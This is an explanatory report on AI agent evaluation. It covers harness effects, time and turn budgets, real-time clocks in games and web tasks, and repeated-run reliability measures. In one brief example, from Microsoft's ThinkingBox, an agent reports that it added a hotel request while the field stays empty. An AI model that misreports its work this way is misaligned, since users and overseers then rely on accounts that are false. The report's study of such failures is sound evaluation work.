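The harness also affects how often a model stops early. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticDataBench*, tested three models in four harnesses on 344 data-analysis tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped without a solution in Codex, where it averaged 31.6%, compared with 46.6% in Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the model. The model also made poor use of Codex's system for compressing a long history, so early stopping may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a tester who used only Codex would have underestimated the model.

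### Plans that are too slow

A plan can be correct in every step and still take too long. Some tasks in AgenticDataBench use marketing data in files of about a gigabyte. In most of the harnesses, agents tended to write a separate program for each step, and each program reloaded the whole file. The marketing tasks had the largest share of failures from time and step limits. The Smolagents harness keeps loaded data in memory between steps, and all three models got their best marketing scores in it. A test on small files would not reveal this problem.

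Time limits on individual steps can also change which plan an agent chooses. The DA-Agent harness stops any step that takes more than a minute, which is often too short to train a statistical model on a large table. Agents in this harness switched to simpler models, so their low scores for training models partly reflect the one-minute limit.

In one example from InnovatorBench, an agent needed a language model to process a large amount of text. It used Transformers, a general-purpose library, although it was free to use vLLM, which is designed for this kind of work and would have been much more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because a time limit gives an agent no direct reward for efficiency, and because vLLM is fairly new, so models may have seen few examples of it in training.

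To avoid a slow plan, an agent has to estimate how long the work will take before committing to it. The *SINGULARITY-BENCH* task in which MiniMax M3's session ended after 53 minutes tests this ability. The agent chooses the size of a language model and trains it from scratch. A larger model can learn more from each piece of text, but it processes less text in the time available.

Claude Opus 5.5 measured the hardware's speed and chose a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which it trained on 21.6 billion tokens. It also tied part of the training schedule to the clock so that the final phase would end before the deadline. The two agents that used GLM 5.3 chose larger models and didn't get the faster, compiled version of the training code working. They trained on only 6.5 billion and 7.9 billion tokens.

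The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The model Opus 5.5 trained scored 12.77, compared with 14.81 and 16.31 for the models the GLM agents trained. A published recipe written by people scored 14.17 in the same 12 hours with about twice as much computation. The training methods differed in other ways too, so planning can't explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows a strong agent can fit its work to a long time budget. Opus 5.5 did so at its maximum reasoning effort, but at lower settings it stopped hours early on the serving task.

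### Would a larger budget help?

Suppose that a task has no random element and that the agent behaves the same way whatever the cap. If the agent would submit a correct answer to task i on turn Tᵢ, its score with a cap of b turns is

score(b) = (number of tasks with Tᵢ ≤ b) / n

where n is the number of tasks. Under these assumptions a higher cap can never lower the score, but it can help one agent much more than another.

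In this made-up example, two agents attempt ten tasks. The fast agent starts making changes immediately. It solves six tasks, on turns 6, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 18, and repeats the same steps without progress on the other four. The careful agent reads the files and runs tests first. It solves nine tasks, on turns 15, 17, 19, 28, 35, 41, 52, 66 and 90, and never solves the tenth.

| Turn cap | Fast agent: tasks solved | Careful agent: tasks solved |
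|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 6 | 5 |
| 60 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 6 | 9 |

With a cap of 20 turns, the fast agent solves twice as many tasks as the careful one. When the same two agents have a cap of 100, the careful agent solves 50% more tasks than the fast one. Under the higher cap, the fast agent uses 320 more turns without solving any more tasks, while the careful agent uses 272 more turns and solves six more tasks. Which ranking is more useful depends on how many turns a user is willing to allow.

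Sun and colleagues tried raising the limits in AgenticDataBench. They reran a sample of up to ten failed tasks with more steps or more total time, and did the same for tasks in which a single step had timed out. Neither change improved scores significantly. More total time mostly prolonged unproductive loops, and longer steps sometimes led agents to a worse approach.

The sample is small, and the original limits were generous. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks had exceeded the overall limits, and the agents on those tasks were probably stuck, like the fast agent on its last four tasks. A tight limit also cuts off agents that are working well. The finding therefore suggests that raising a loose limit would not help much, but it is weak evidence about raising a tight one.

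Some harnesses in *SINGULARITY-BENCH* set turn limits that were too low for the time available. The benchmark allowed each run four hours and set no turn limit that would end it sooner. Kimi K3, working in Codex, built a harness with a fixed cap of 800 turns, which ended four runs, all using MiniMax M3, after 1.1 to 2.0 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also in Codex, set a cap of 400 turns, which ended six runs after 35 to 105 minutes.

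These turns averaged between about 5 and 16 seconds. To fill four hours, they would have had to average 18 seconds with the 800-turn cap and 36 seconds with the 400-turn cap. A turn cap therefore penalizes a model that works in many short steps, while a time limit penalizes slow steps. Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the harnesses without the caps, so nobody knows how many of the ten runs would have scored higher, and some might only have kept repeating themselves.

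A budget that looks large enough can also become too small when an agent improves. In the medical tasks in *Aegis*, GPT-4.1 originally never ran out of turns or tokens, but only because it stopped too early. Its usual mistake was to read only the first part of a patient's records. After Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records remained, the agent fetched more of them, and four tasks then exceeded the token limit. Total failures still fell from 11 to 5 of the 30 tasks.

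A tester can find out how much the turn cap matters by recording the turn on which each run submits its answer. Runs with a cap of 100 turns then give an estimate of the score at 20, 40 or 60. The estimate may be wrong if the agent knows its cap, because an agent with only 20 turns might skip the tests and start editing. To measure how well an agent adapts to a smaller budget, the tester has to run it again and tell it the smaller number.

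## What happens when the world keeps moving while the model thinks?

A correct action can fail because it arrives too late. Most agent benchmarks hide this problem because the environment waits for the model's reply, so taking twenty seconds to choose a move is no worse than taking half a second. When researchers let the same games keep running while the model chose a move, scores usually fell sharply. In one comparison, a model that had outscored a faster one in most of the paused games scored far below it in the running games. But speed alone didn't produce good scores, and in at least one game a delay did little harm.

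### From observation to effect

Under a live clock, unlike a paused one, the environment keeps changing while the model replies. Pan and colleagues measure the delay in two ways. If the model receives an observation at time tₒ, replies at time tᵣ, and the action takes effect at time tₐ, then

response latency = tᵣ − tₒ

action age = tₐ − tₒ

Action age can be longer than response latency because many games accept a move only at fixed moments, called ticks.

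In one Snake game, the snake moves once every 667 milliseconds and is heading down. At tick 201, the model receives the board and chooses to turn left, which is safe from the snake's current square. The reply takes 824 milliseconds, so the snake has moved one square further down by the time it arrives. At tick 203, the left turn takes the snake into decoy food, which kills it. If the observation came exactly at tick 201, the action age was about 1,333 milliseconds, or two ticks.

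Under a paused clock, the harness applies the model's action aₜ to the state sₜ that the model saw. Under a live clock, it applies aₜ to a later state sₜ₊ₖ, where k is the number of ticks that passed while the model was thinking. The snake's turn was a stale action, like protecting a player who has already left a game of Secret Mafia. The model in the Mafia game had lost track of what had happened, but the model playing snake received an up-to-date board, which changed before the harness applied its action.

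### StarCraft with and without a pause

Researchers commonly pause the game while the model thinks, even in games designed for real-time play. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes the usual method for language-model agents in that game, which is to stop the game engine until the model responds. Pausing lets researchers measure the quality of decisions separately from speed.

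*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 commercial video games, compared StarCraft II games that paused while the models thought with games played in real time. Against the harder built-in opponent, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every paused game and GPT-4o-mini won 75%, but all three lost every game in real time. Against an easier opponent, all three won every paused game, but only GPT-4o also won in real time.

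GPT-4o-mini was the fastest model, averaging 19.6 seconds per step, compared with 27.2 for GPT-4o and 99.2 for Gemini. But it may have been too weak a player to make up for the remaining delay. All three models are now old, and the scores come in steps of 25%, which suggests about four games per condition.

### The same tasks under different clocks

Pan and colleagues made a much larger comparison with newer models. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, a running game with obstacles (Temple), a flying and shooting game (River), and a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes (Bird). Each task fixes the level, difficulty and budget, so the researchers could run the same tasks with the game paused during each reply, running at normal speed, or running at 1.5 or 2 times normal speed.

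The model reads a text description of the game instead of seeing the screen. Until the model replies, the previous control stays active, so Mario keeps running toward whatever is in front of him. The score is the furthest progress in a run as a percentage of a target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake or 25 pipes in Bird.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model that reasons before it answers, and Jev, a decision model that chooses from a list of options instead of composing an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per reply at medium reasoning effort, while Jev took about half a second. Each score below is an average over ten test tasks.

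| Game type | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six game types when the games were paused, but worse in all six when they kept running. Its live average was 1.51, against 13.51 for Jev. In live Snake, it ate about one piece of food in ten games. Its median reply there took 14 seconds, long enough for the snake to move 21 times.

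Jev lost about half its average score too. Its Snake score fell from 39.7 to 15.0, even though at least 95% of its replies took 0.44 seconds or less and the game allowed 0.667 seconds between moves. A few late replies may be enough to cause this, since a single bad turn ends the game. When the game ran 1.5 times as fast, the score dropped to 2.5.

Jev did worse live in every type except Bird. In Bird, the model chooses a whole schedule of flaps, which the harness carries out while waiting for the next reply. Pan and colleagues suggest that this planning ahead protects the score, but they didn't test this separately.

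Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of latency differently, by adding increasingly long delays to the *ROAR* shooting games. The average score fell steadily from 0.33 to 0.12 as the delays grew. They also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro extra information about depth and sound. This helped slightly when the game waited for each reply but not when it advanced in real time every 250 milliseconds, presumably because the extra input took longer to process. An improvement found in a paused environment may therefore disappear in real time.

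### Fast replies are not enough

Speed can almost entirely determine who wins a simple game. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, agents with just 20% shorter response times consistently beat slower ones. The game has little strategic depth, and small models can play it well with a good prompt.

Among models quick enough to take part in RealtimeBench, the quality of decisions matters more than replying half a second sooner. Pan and colleagues ran 13 models on the live tasks, including ten decision models that each averaged less than a second per reply. None scored above 16.62 out of 100. StartLux 27B, which got that score, was the second slowest of the ten at 0.82 seconds, while the fastest, JevK5 4B, replied in 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42.

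Two language models promoted for their speed also did poorly. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed scored 5.95 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 2.44. MiMo's typical reply in Mario took 0.88 seconds, but one in twenty took 13.6 seconds or more, so its typical speed is a poor guide to how often it acts in time.

### Instructions from a slow model to a fast one

A slow model can still be useful if it does its reasoning before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol teach Jev. Jev first played practice tasks under the live clock. GPT-6.1 Sol studied the failures, returned to saved moments in those games, and tried other actions with the game paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions, which Jev tried at live speed so that GPT-6.1 Sol could revise them.

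For example, one instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. One for Snake was to check the turn after next and keep an escape route instead of following food into a dead end. The researchers adopted new instructions for a type of game only if they raised Jev's average on ten separate validation tasks. During the final test, Jev played without calling the teacher.

Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The practice seems to have been essential. After one round, instructions based only on a reading of the failures left the score at 13.08. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14, practice by Jev alone gave 13.07, and both together gave 19.35. These versions didn't get equal amounts of practice, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

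Even with the instructions, Jev scored lower in live games than in paused games without them. The method also requires a game that researchers can save and replay, so it can't be used for many real tasks.

The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models. StartLux 4B improved most, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four fifths of its gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. StartLux 27B rose from 16.62 to 20.43 even though it got worse at Tetris and Temple. The models were tested on the same six types of game, so the result doesn't show that the instructions would help in a new one.

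### Counting time in tokens

If a test measures time in seconds, a model can miss a deadline because the server or network is slow. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates one after another. Its test, Real-Time Reasoning Gym, advances a game by one step each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the test uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

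Suppose the game advances every 8,000 tokens and a model generates 20,000 before it gives a move. The first two steps pass with the default action, and the move takes effect on the third. To convert tokens into seconds, Wen and colleagues timed DeepSeek's service and found that each token took about 0.047 seconds. A step of 8,000 tokens therefore lasts about

8,000 × 0.0473 ≈ 378 seconds

which is a little over six minutes. The 20,000 tokens would take almost 16 minutes. These are very slow games compared with Pan's Snake, and the pressure comes from how much the model writes.

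The researchers compared two models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, in three games: crossing a road, Snake, and cooking with a partner. V3 answers without a long reasoning phase and acted on every step. R1 reasons at length and then produces a plan for several steps. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 kept planning, and near the end of each step V3 read the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chose a move. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over the three games at medium difficulty.

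| Tokens per game step | V3, quick replies | R1, long plans | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The models played the same games, with only the length of each step changed. R1 scored more than twice as high as V3 when a step lasted 32,000 tokens, but V3 scored higher at 8,000 tokens and below.

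V3 played the hard games poorly despite its steady score. With steps of 8,000 tokens, it averaged 0.89 in the easy versions of the games and 0.15 in the hard ones. In one Snake game, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. R1 recognized the trap, but it was reasoning about an outdated board. The combined agent avoided the trap.

AgileThinker has an unfair advantage because it runs two models at once. When the two had to share one model's token allowance, the combined agent still scored between 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games, higher than either model alone. Simply cutting R1's reasoning short didn't work, because R1 then usually produced no action.

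Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern in the road-crossing game. With reasoning on, it scored 0.93 at 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 at 4,000, while without reasoning it scored 0.12 throughout. All of these models are now old. In a repeat of the main test with steps of six real minutes, the combined agent again did best in all three games.

### Web tasks under three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of live clock and a paused one on 30 web tasks and 20 games. It is separate from Pan's RealtimeBench, despite the similar name. The web tasks include placing a winning bid before an auction closes and reserving a seat before someone else takes it. The model receives at most one screenshot per second, along with a list of the things it can click. If its reply takes longer than a second, it misses the screenshots in between.

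The token clock runs at 64 tokens per simulated second, so a reply of n tokens takes effect after n / 64 seconds. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to make its first move and used 1,501 tokens rechecking coordinates. The reply took 12.52 seconds in real time, so the model ran out of time. Under the token clock, the same reply would have taken 1,501 / 64, or about 23.5 seconds. Counting tokens removes the advantage a model gets from a fast server when replies are timed by a wall clock.

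The table gives the percentage of tasks that six models completed at low reasoning effort. The wall-clock figures are averages of three runs, and the others appear to come from a single run.

| Model | Paused | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62 | 44 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 | 54 | 27.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 24 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 34 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22 | 2 | 13.3 |
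| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 22 | 15.3 |

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 scored almost the same when the clock was paused, but Gemini completed about twice as many tasks as either of the others under the wall clock. The last two models in the table are designed for live conversation and respond quickly. They did about as well as Opus 5 under the wall clock but much worse under the token clock, so fast serving may explain much of their real-time performance. One task is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. GPT-Realtime-2 scored higher under the token clock than with no time pressure, probably by chance.

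The token clock depends on how many tokens the researchers count as one second. When Tang and colleagues doubled the rate to 128 tokens per second, Kimi K3's score jumped from 24% to 58% while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at about 32%, reversing the two models' ranking. Models also divide text into tokens differently, and Wen and colleagues warn against using their token clock to compare unrelated models. Decision models that don't report how many tokens they generate can't take this test. A token clock is most useful for comparing versions of one agent, while a wall clock is better for judging whether a particular service will act in time.

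More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. Under the token clock, it lowered Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Under the wall clock, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 18.0% to 10.7%. The reasoning setting that scores best with the clock paused may not be best for a task with a deadline.

### The best models still miss the moment

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models in real time. GPT-6 Astra did best by a wide margin, completing 42.7% of tasks on average at high reasoning effort, with a best run of 44%. It completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 16.7%. Both models are one version behind the strongest models of December 2026.

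GPT-6 Astra took about four seconds per decision. Jev, which could attempt only the web tasks, took half a second but completed only 20% of them. Being slow severely hurt a model's performance in Pan's games, but four seconds is often fast enough on a web page, and then understanding the task matters more than speed.

A comparison with people supports this. In the games, human players succeeded 72.0% of the time and acted every 0.87 seconds on average. The best agent result was 31.7%, and agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%, even though people could read the instructions in advance for as long as they liked. The web tasks must therefore be hard for reasons other than the need to react quickly, such as detailed rules.

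The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to label the main cause of 2,326 failures under the wall clock. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the tested model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change in the environment. Another 15.8% came from mistakes in clicking or typing, and 20.6% were unfinished runs with no clearer cause. These percentages are best treated as rough estimates because a model assigned the labels.

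A faster server would not fix some of these failures. One task required GPT-5.6 Sol to close two cancelled boat trips on a booking site. It closed both, but an update then reopened one. Six seconds after the change, the model received a screenshot showing 14 places for sale. This was early enough to act on, but the model waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving customers able to book a cancelled trip.

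### Deadlines for an assistant

An assistant that handles messages and appointments needs to act at the right time, though it rarely needs to react within a second. It might have to book a taxi if a friend hasn't replied in ten minutes, which means noticing that something has not happened. *Gaia2*, the smartphone benchmark from Froger and colleagues, includes similar tasks, in which the agent must start an action at a set time or in response to an event. Its 800 original scenarios run on a platform described in *ARE* (2025), where time keeps passing while the agent works and events such as new messages can change the situation.

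GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, succeeding on 42% of first attempts, yet it failed on the time-sensitive tasks. The model with the highest average can therefore be a poor choice for work with deadlines. No model was best at everything, and Kimi K2 led the open models with 21%. These results, which date from early 2026 or before, don't show how many of the failures came from slow replies, because an agent that answers quickly can still miss a deadline through bad planning.

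### When delay does little harm

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGameArena*, found an exception to the usual drop in scores. They tested four models on some of the benchmark's 12 new video games under two clocks. Both clocks pause the game during the call to the model. Under the first, the model's action then takes effect immediately. Under the second, the game first runs for as long as the model took to compute its reply, excluding network delays. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each cell shows the score without the delay, then with it.

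| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastStand | 0.147 → 0.248 | 0.144 → 0.154 | 0.148 → 0.253 | 0.416 → 0.324 |
| MonsterShoot | 0.362 → 0.180 | 0.166 → 0.116 | 0.326 → 0.138 | 0.464 → 0.056 |
| SoloCraft | 0.228 → 0.080 | 0.124 → 0.072 | 0.084 → 0.040 | 0.252 → 0.052 |
| SharedFloor | 0.152 → 0.048 | 0.148 → 0.028 | 0.068 → 0.024 | 0.368 → 0.048 |

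In LastStand, the player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away. Two models survived longer with the delay, one hardly changed, and only GPT-5.5 did worse. Lin and colleagues explain that the best strategy is to stand still on a safe tile and move only when that tile is about to fall. A delayed model makes fewer moves, so it has fewer chances to walk off the edge.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 played LastStand over several rounds without the delay and wrote itself advice between rounds. Its best advice was to stay still unless its own tile turned red, and its score rose by 0.641. The delay may have prevented some of the same unnecessary moves. But each score is an average of only five games, and scores varied a lot between games, so both improvements could be due to chance.

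The delay lowered every model's score in the other three games. MonsterShoot requires constant aiming, and GPT-5.5, the slowest of the four models, lost almost all of its score. In SoloCraft, players collect and deliver items before time runs out. GPT-5.5 took about 43 actions per game without the delay and 8 with it, but scored about the same per action, so the delay had the same effect as a much smaller turn budget. GPT-5.5 also lost the most in SharedFloor, a cooperative delivery game, but it had led by so much without the delay that it still tied for first.

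Delay had a different effect in MidlineClash, where two players compete to deliver items. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten games without the delay. With the delay, it won five, lost three and drew two, and the scores were much lower. Lin and colleagues say that both players face the same delay, although GPT-5.5 needed about 16 seconds per decision and the other models 4 to 7. An equal delay would make sense if the game runs as a synchronous loop, in which the faster player waits for the slower one. If each player could act as soon as it was ready, GPT-5.5 might have lost its lead altogether.

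## What do repeated runs show that one run hides?

An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. A benchmark that runs each task once gives an average success rate but can't show which successes the agent would repeat. Testers can find out by running every task several times from the same clean start. In two recent tests, the best agents passed nearly two thirds of tasks on a single attempt, but apparently only a quarter to a half of them on every attempt.

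Testers can also give an agent many tasks in a row without clearing its memory or files, which is closer to how people use an assistant. Agents often work faster this way, but the evidence that it improves their final work is mixed, and leftovers from earlier tasks can make that work worse.

### At least once, or every time

The two standard measures of repeated attempts are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests, while pass^k suits work where every attempt must succeed, such as issuing refunds.

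HumanEval, a 2021 coding benchmark, made pass@k a common measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits pass^k to the 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A tester doesn't know p, but can run the task n times and count the successes, c. Using c/n in place of p gives a biased estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the tester runs the task twice. The true pass^2 is 25%, but the tester's estimate will be 100% a quarter of the time, 25% half the time and 0% the remaining quarter, which averages 37.5%.

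The usual estimators avoid this by counting groups of runs. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Then

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If 7 of 10 runs succeed and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. All three runs succeed in 35 of these groups, and all three fail in one. The estimates are therefore 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

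### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how reliably they complete individual tasks. For example, one agent might succeed 70% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
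| Uneven | 70% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

The even agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, so its pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed, is 0.7^8, or about 6%. The uneven agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.4^8, or almost exactly 50%. Users can learn which tasks the uneven agent reliably completes and stop checking those, but they need to check every task they give the even agent.

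Both agents would score about 70 on a single run of 100 tasks. A second run would start to show the difference between them, because the even agent would succeed again on about 70% of the tasks it had passed, and the uneven agent on about 83%. The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large in practice, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the xiangqi endgames.

### Everyday tasks, run again

Repeated runs are informative only if the grader checks whether the agent completed the task. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the agent's last message might pass this run, so ThinkingBox inspects the records the agent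 leaves behind.

LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* reports results for agents that each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. The strongest model passes 65.36% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25.25% under repetition. That is 128 tasks, presumably the ones it passed all 20 times. If so, it passed about 54% of its attempts at the other 379. Its success rate would then vary widely between tasks, because a model with a 65.36% chance on every task would pass only about 0.02% of them 20 times in a row.

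ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, gives agents short requests in workspaces cluttered with emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. It has 100 tasks and covers 13 models in five harnesses. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the best models completed about 60% of the tasks, including GPT-6 Astra, with 62.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of December 2026.

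Rubio-Licht also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 75% in one test and 49% after two repeats. A score on 100 tasks would rarely change that much by chance. The figures more likely mean that Astra passed 75% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 49% all three times. This would fit its 62.5% average if Astra passed the tasks with mixed results about half the time.

In ShellBench, 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. Such omissions could easily vary from run to run, although the article doesn't link them to differences between runs.

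Repetition also changes how models compare on price. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at 17 cents per run, while Astra cost $1.01, so six attempts by Sol cost about as much as one by Astra. The six attempts may be a better buy if a program can check the results, but the extra attempts don't help if every result has to be right and nobody checks.

### Why reliability lagged behind accuracy

Pass^k measures only one aspect of reliability. An agent may also fail because someone reworded the request, or fail while expressing full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

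| Group | What it measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when conditions change | Tool faults, altered tool formats and five rewordings of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence after finishing |
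| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do | A language model searched the runs for violations |

The tests covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all older than the strongest models of December 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

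Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

Most models coped well with tool faults such as timeouts, which agrees with what Mazumder and Lia found about visible failures. Many still lost accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues reworded a request without changing its meaning. They call this pattern counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than new wording.

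Newer models' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates. But a model's confidence can match its average success rate without distinguishing its successes from its failures. Newer models generally got better at this on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA. They also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

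The finding about consistency depends partly on the formula. If p is the success rate on a task, the task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the score is the average over all tasks. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The even agent would score 0.16 and the uneven agent 0.52. A model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.

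This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Neither explanation applies to sensitivity to wording, which the researchers measured as a share of each model's normal accuracy.

Five runs per task is also a small sample for this formula. An agent whose results were coin tosses should score 0 but would average 0.2, because some tasks would come out the same way four or five times by luck. Real agents may therefore be even less consistent than their scores suggest. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' replies where they could, which might make agents look more consistent than they are at ordinary settings.

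### Sessions without a reset

In all these tests, the harness restores the environment before each run. An assistant that works for someone all week has no such reset, so its old messages, files and mistakes are still there when it starts the next job.

Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, in which Froger and colleagues turned Gaia2 and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro into sequences of tasks. Agents that did well on separate tasks did noticeably worse when context, files and errors remained from earlier tasks, though Voss doesn't give the size of the drop. Froger and colleagues also trained agents on whole sequences with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. According to Voss, this made the agents more reliable, including on kinds of task they had not trained on.

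*HandsOffBench* (2026) supports the first finding. Its 32 everyday projects can take thousands of steps in a simulated world of 70 web applications, and later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No agent completed an entire project.

The researchers then gave agents some of the same subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring criteria. The agents did substantially better on them than they had inside complete projects, so the difficulty of the subtasks can't explain all of the failures.

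Leftover work can also cause problems for an agent that didn't produce it. *SWE-Residual* (2026) took coding and terminal tasks that an agent had solved from a clean start and had it retry them from a state containing earlier work. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 75.4% of the coding tasks it had solved before. Across three models and two benchmarks, failure rates ranged from 61.9% to 81.3%.

Some of these failures probably have nothing to do with the inherited work. The even agent would fail 30% of its solved tasks on a second attempt from a clean start, because it solved some of them by luck the first time. A second clean run would show how much of the 60% to 80% comes from ordinary inconsistency. Luck could explain all of it only if the agent were very inconsistent.

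Damage can also build up too slowly for a single attempt to reveal. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* discusses DELEGATE-52, a stress test in which models work on the same material over 20 delegated rounds. With strong models, the material lost roughly 19% to 34% of its fidelity, meaning how well it preserved what it should. The loss averaged only 1% to 2% per round, but it came from sparse, serious errors, so many single rounds would have looked perfect. Python code lost less than 1% over the whole test.

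### Does experience help with the next task?

Keeping the state can also help, because an agent that has already worked with a database shouldn't have to learn its layout again. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures this by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain is the difference between the two scores, so a strong model that learns nothing can score well but will have a gain of zero.

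In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure labels. It has to discover, for example, that the database records electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

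To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a normalized gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in the prompt, had a normalized gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes in a scratchpad instead. ACE, a dedicated memory system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and was the most expensive system tested. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The models date from before the second half of 2026, but each result is an average of five runs, in most cases with the problems in different orders.

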